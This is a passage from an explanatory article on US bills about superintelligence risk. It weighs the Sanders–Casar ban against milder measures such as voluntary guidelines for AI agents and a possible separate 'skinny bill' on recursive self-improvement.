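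Some of the critics are also worried about the danger. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But when the sponsors announced their plan in early September, he opposed a permanent ban by the United States alone (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The pause in the bill is formally temporary, but it could last indefinitely if a president or Congress never staffed the new department.

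Congress has milder options. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. A 2025 Senate bill would first collect test results and require a detailed recommendation to Congress within 360 days, according to its text on congress.wiki. Congress could pass either measure without deciding how likely a catastrophe is, although voluntary guidelines may change little and 360 days is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

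The Sanders–Casar bill combines modest measures with drastic ones. Even a sceptic might accept its advisory board of experts, or a requirement that companies submit their plans before development. The permanent ban would give up whatever benefits superintelligence might bring, so it is hard to justify if the risk is 0.12% and much easier if it is 20%. If Congress voted on these parts separately, members could adopt the modest ones without first agreeing on the risk. Casar has already suggested splitting off a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. That bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that, according to Reason, the current bill uses once and never defines.
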